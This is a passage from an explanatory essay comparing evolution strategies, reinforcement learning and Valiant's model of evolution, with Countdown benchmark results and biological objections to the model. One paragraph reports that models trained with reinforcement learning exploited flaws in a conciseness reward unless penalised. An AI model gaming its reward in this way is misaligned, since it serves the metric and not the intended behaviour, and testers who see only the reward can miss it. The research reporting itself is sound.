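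Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For GRPO, it gives the result from the better of two settings.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
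| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Surprisingly, 30 scores per round are enough to usefully adjust billions of weights. It probably helps that gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of text, so the results don't show that scores alone could produce a language model from random weights.

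Reinforcement learning also uses a single reward for each answer, but it uses more than the reward to update the weights. In its simplest form, it multiplies the reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the chance of giving that answer. The update therefore depends on the network's internal structure, even though the reward depends only on behaviour.

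| Method | Feedback | How it chooses the next parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in Valiant's model | one average score per variant | keeps one variant |
| Evolution strategies | one reward per altered copy | combines all the alterations |
| Reinforcement learning | one reward per answer | uses gradients of the answer's probability |
| Gradient descent on labelled examples | the error on each example | uses gradients of the error |

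Evolution strategies can also favour some equivalent weights over others, because they score a model by how well its altered copies perform. In the two-weight model, noise disturbs the balanced pair least, so its altered copies score better on average than those of the lopsided pair. In a 2018 experiment by Lehman and colleagues, cited by Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies produced networks that were more robust to weight changes than those from a method that scored only a single solution.

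Models can also reach high rewards through different behaviour. Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the training included a further penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably. A tester who knew only the reward would miss this difference.

Scoring a whole model can also reward a relationship between separate answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to make a model's answer to a direct question consistent with its answer to a "meta" question about what it knows. The paper argues that standard backpropagation can't do this because it treats the two prompts as independent inputs. This holds for training on one prompt at a time, but a differentiable loss that combined both outputs would also have a gradient.

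### Objections from biology

Valiant's model also simplifies evolution. In *On the Power of Evolution*, a master's thesis in logic, Sarailidis (2013) objects most strongly to the assumption that only one representation survives each generation. This assumption prevents the model from describing species that evolve together, or organisms whose fitness depends on their competitors.

Valiant had already suggested an answer, which is to treat the surviving representation as the genomes of all N members of a population, placed one after another. The first genome would determine performance, and the rest would form a reserve. A mutation could move any genome to the front and then alter it, and further operations could splice genomes together, as in sexual reproduction.

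This lets the model represent diversity, but it addresses only part of the objection. Each member's performance still depends only on that member and a fixed ideal function, so the members don't affect one another's fitness.

Sarailidis also questions the fixed environment and the distant target. It makes little sense, for example, to judge a single-celled organism by how well it would handle situations that matter to a human. Valiant answers the objection about the target by arguing that evolution proceeds in phases. Simple functions evolve first, and their outputs then serve as inputs to more complex functions with new targets. Sarailidis acknowledges the idea but complains that Valiant barely develops it.

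Kanade and colleagues partly answer the objection about the environment. They prove that every evolvable class has an evolutionary process that keeps its performance above 1 − ε at almost all times while the target changes slowly. The proof doesn't cover sudden changes or an environment that responds to the organism.

Sarailidis also argues that requiring success from any starting point is too strong, because it describes what is bound to evolve instead of what can evolve. Animals evolved from single-celled organisms, but they needn't have been able to evolve from every other starting point. Without this requirement, parity functions still couldn't evolve in Valiant's model, because the limit on statistical queries also applies from a fixed starting point.

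If selection depends only on behaviour, none of these objections makes behaviour a better guide to the representation. But real selection may also depend on other things, such as energy use. A cell that makes unnecessary proteins uses more energy, so two genomes that produce the same useful responses can differ in fitness. Weight decay has a similar effect in training, because it penalises large weights regardless of the network's outputs. Valiant's measure of performance has no term for energy use. A biologist who knew how much energy different mechanisms use could learn something about an organism's mechanism from its survival, even if its responses alone revealed nothing.
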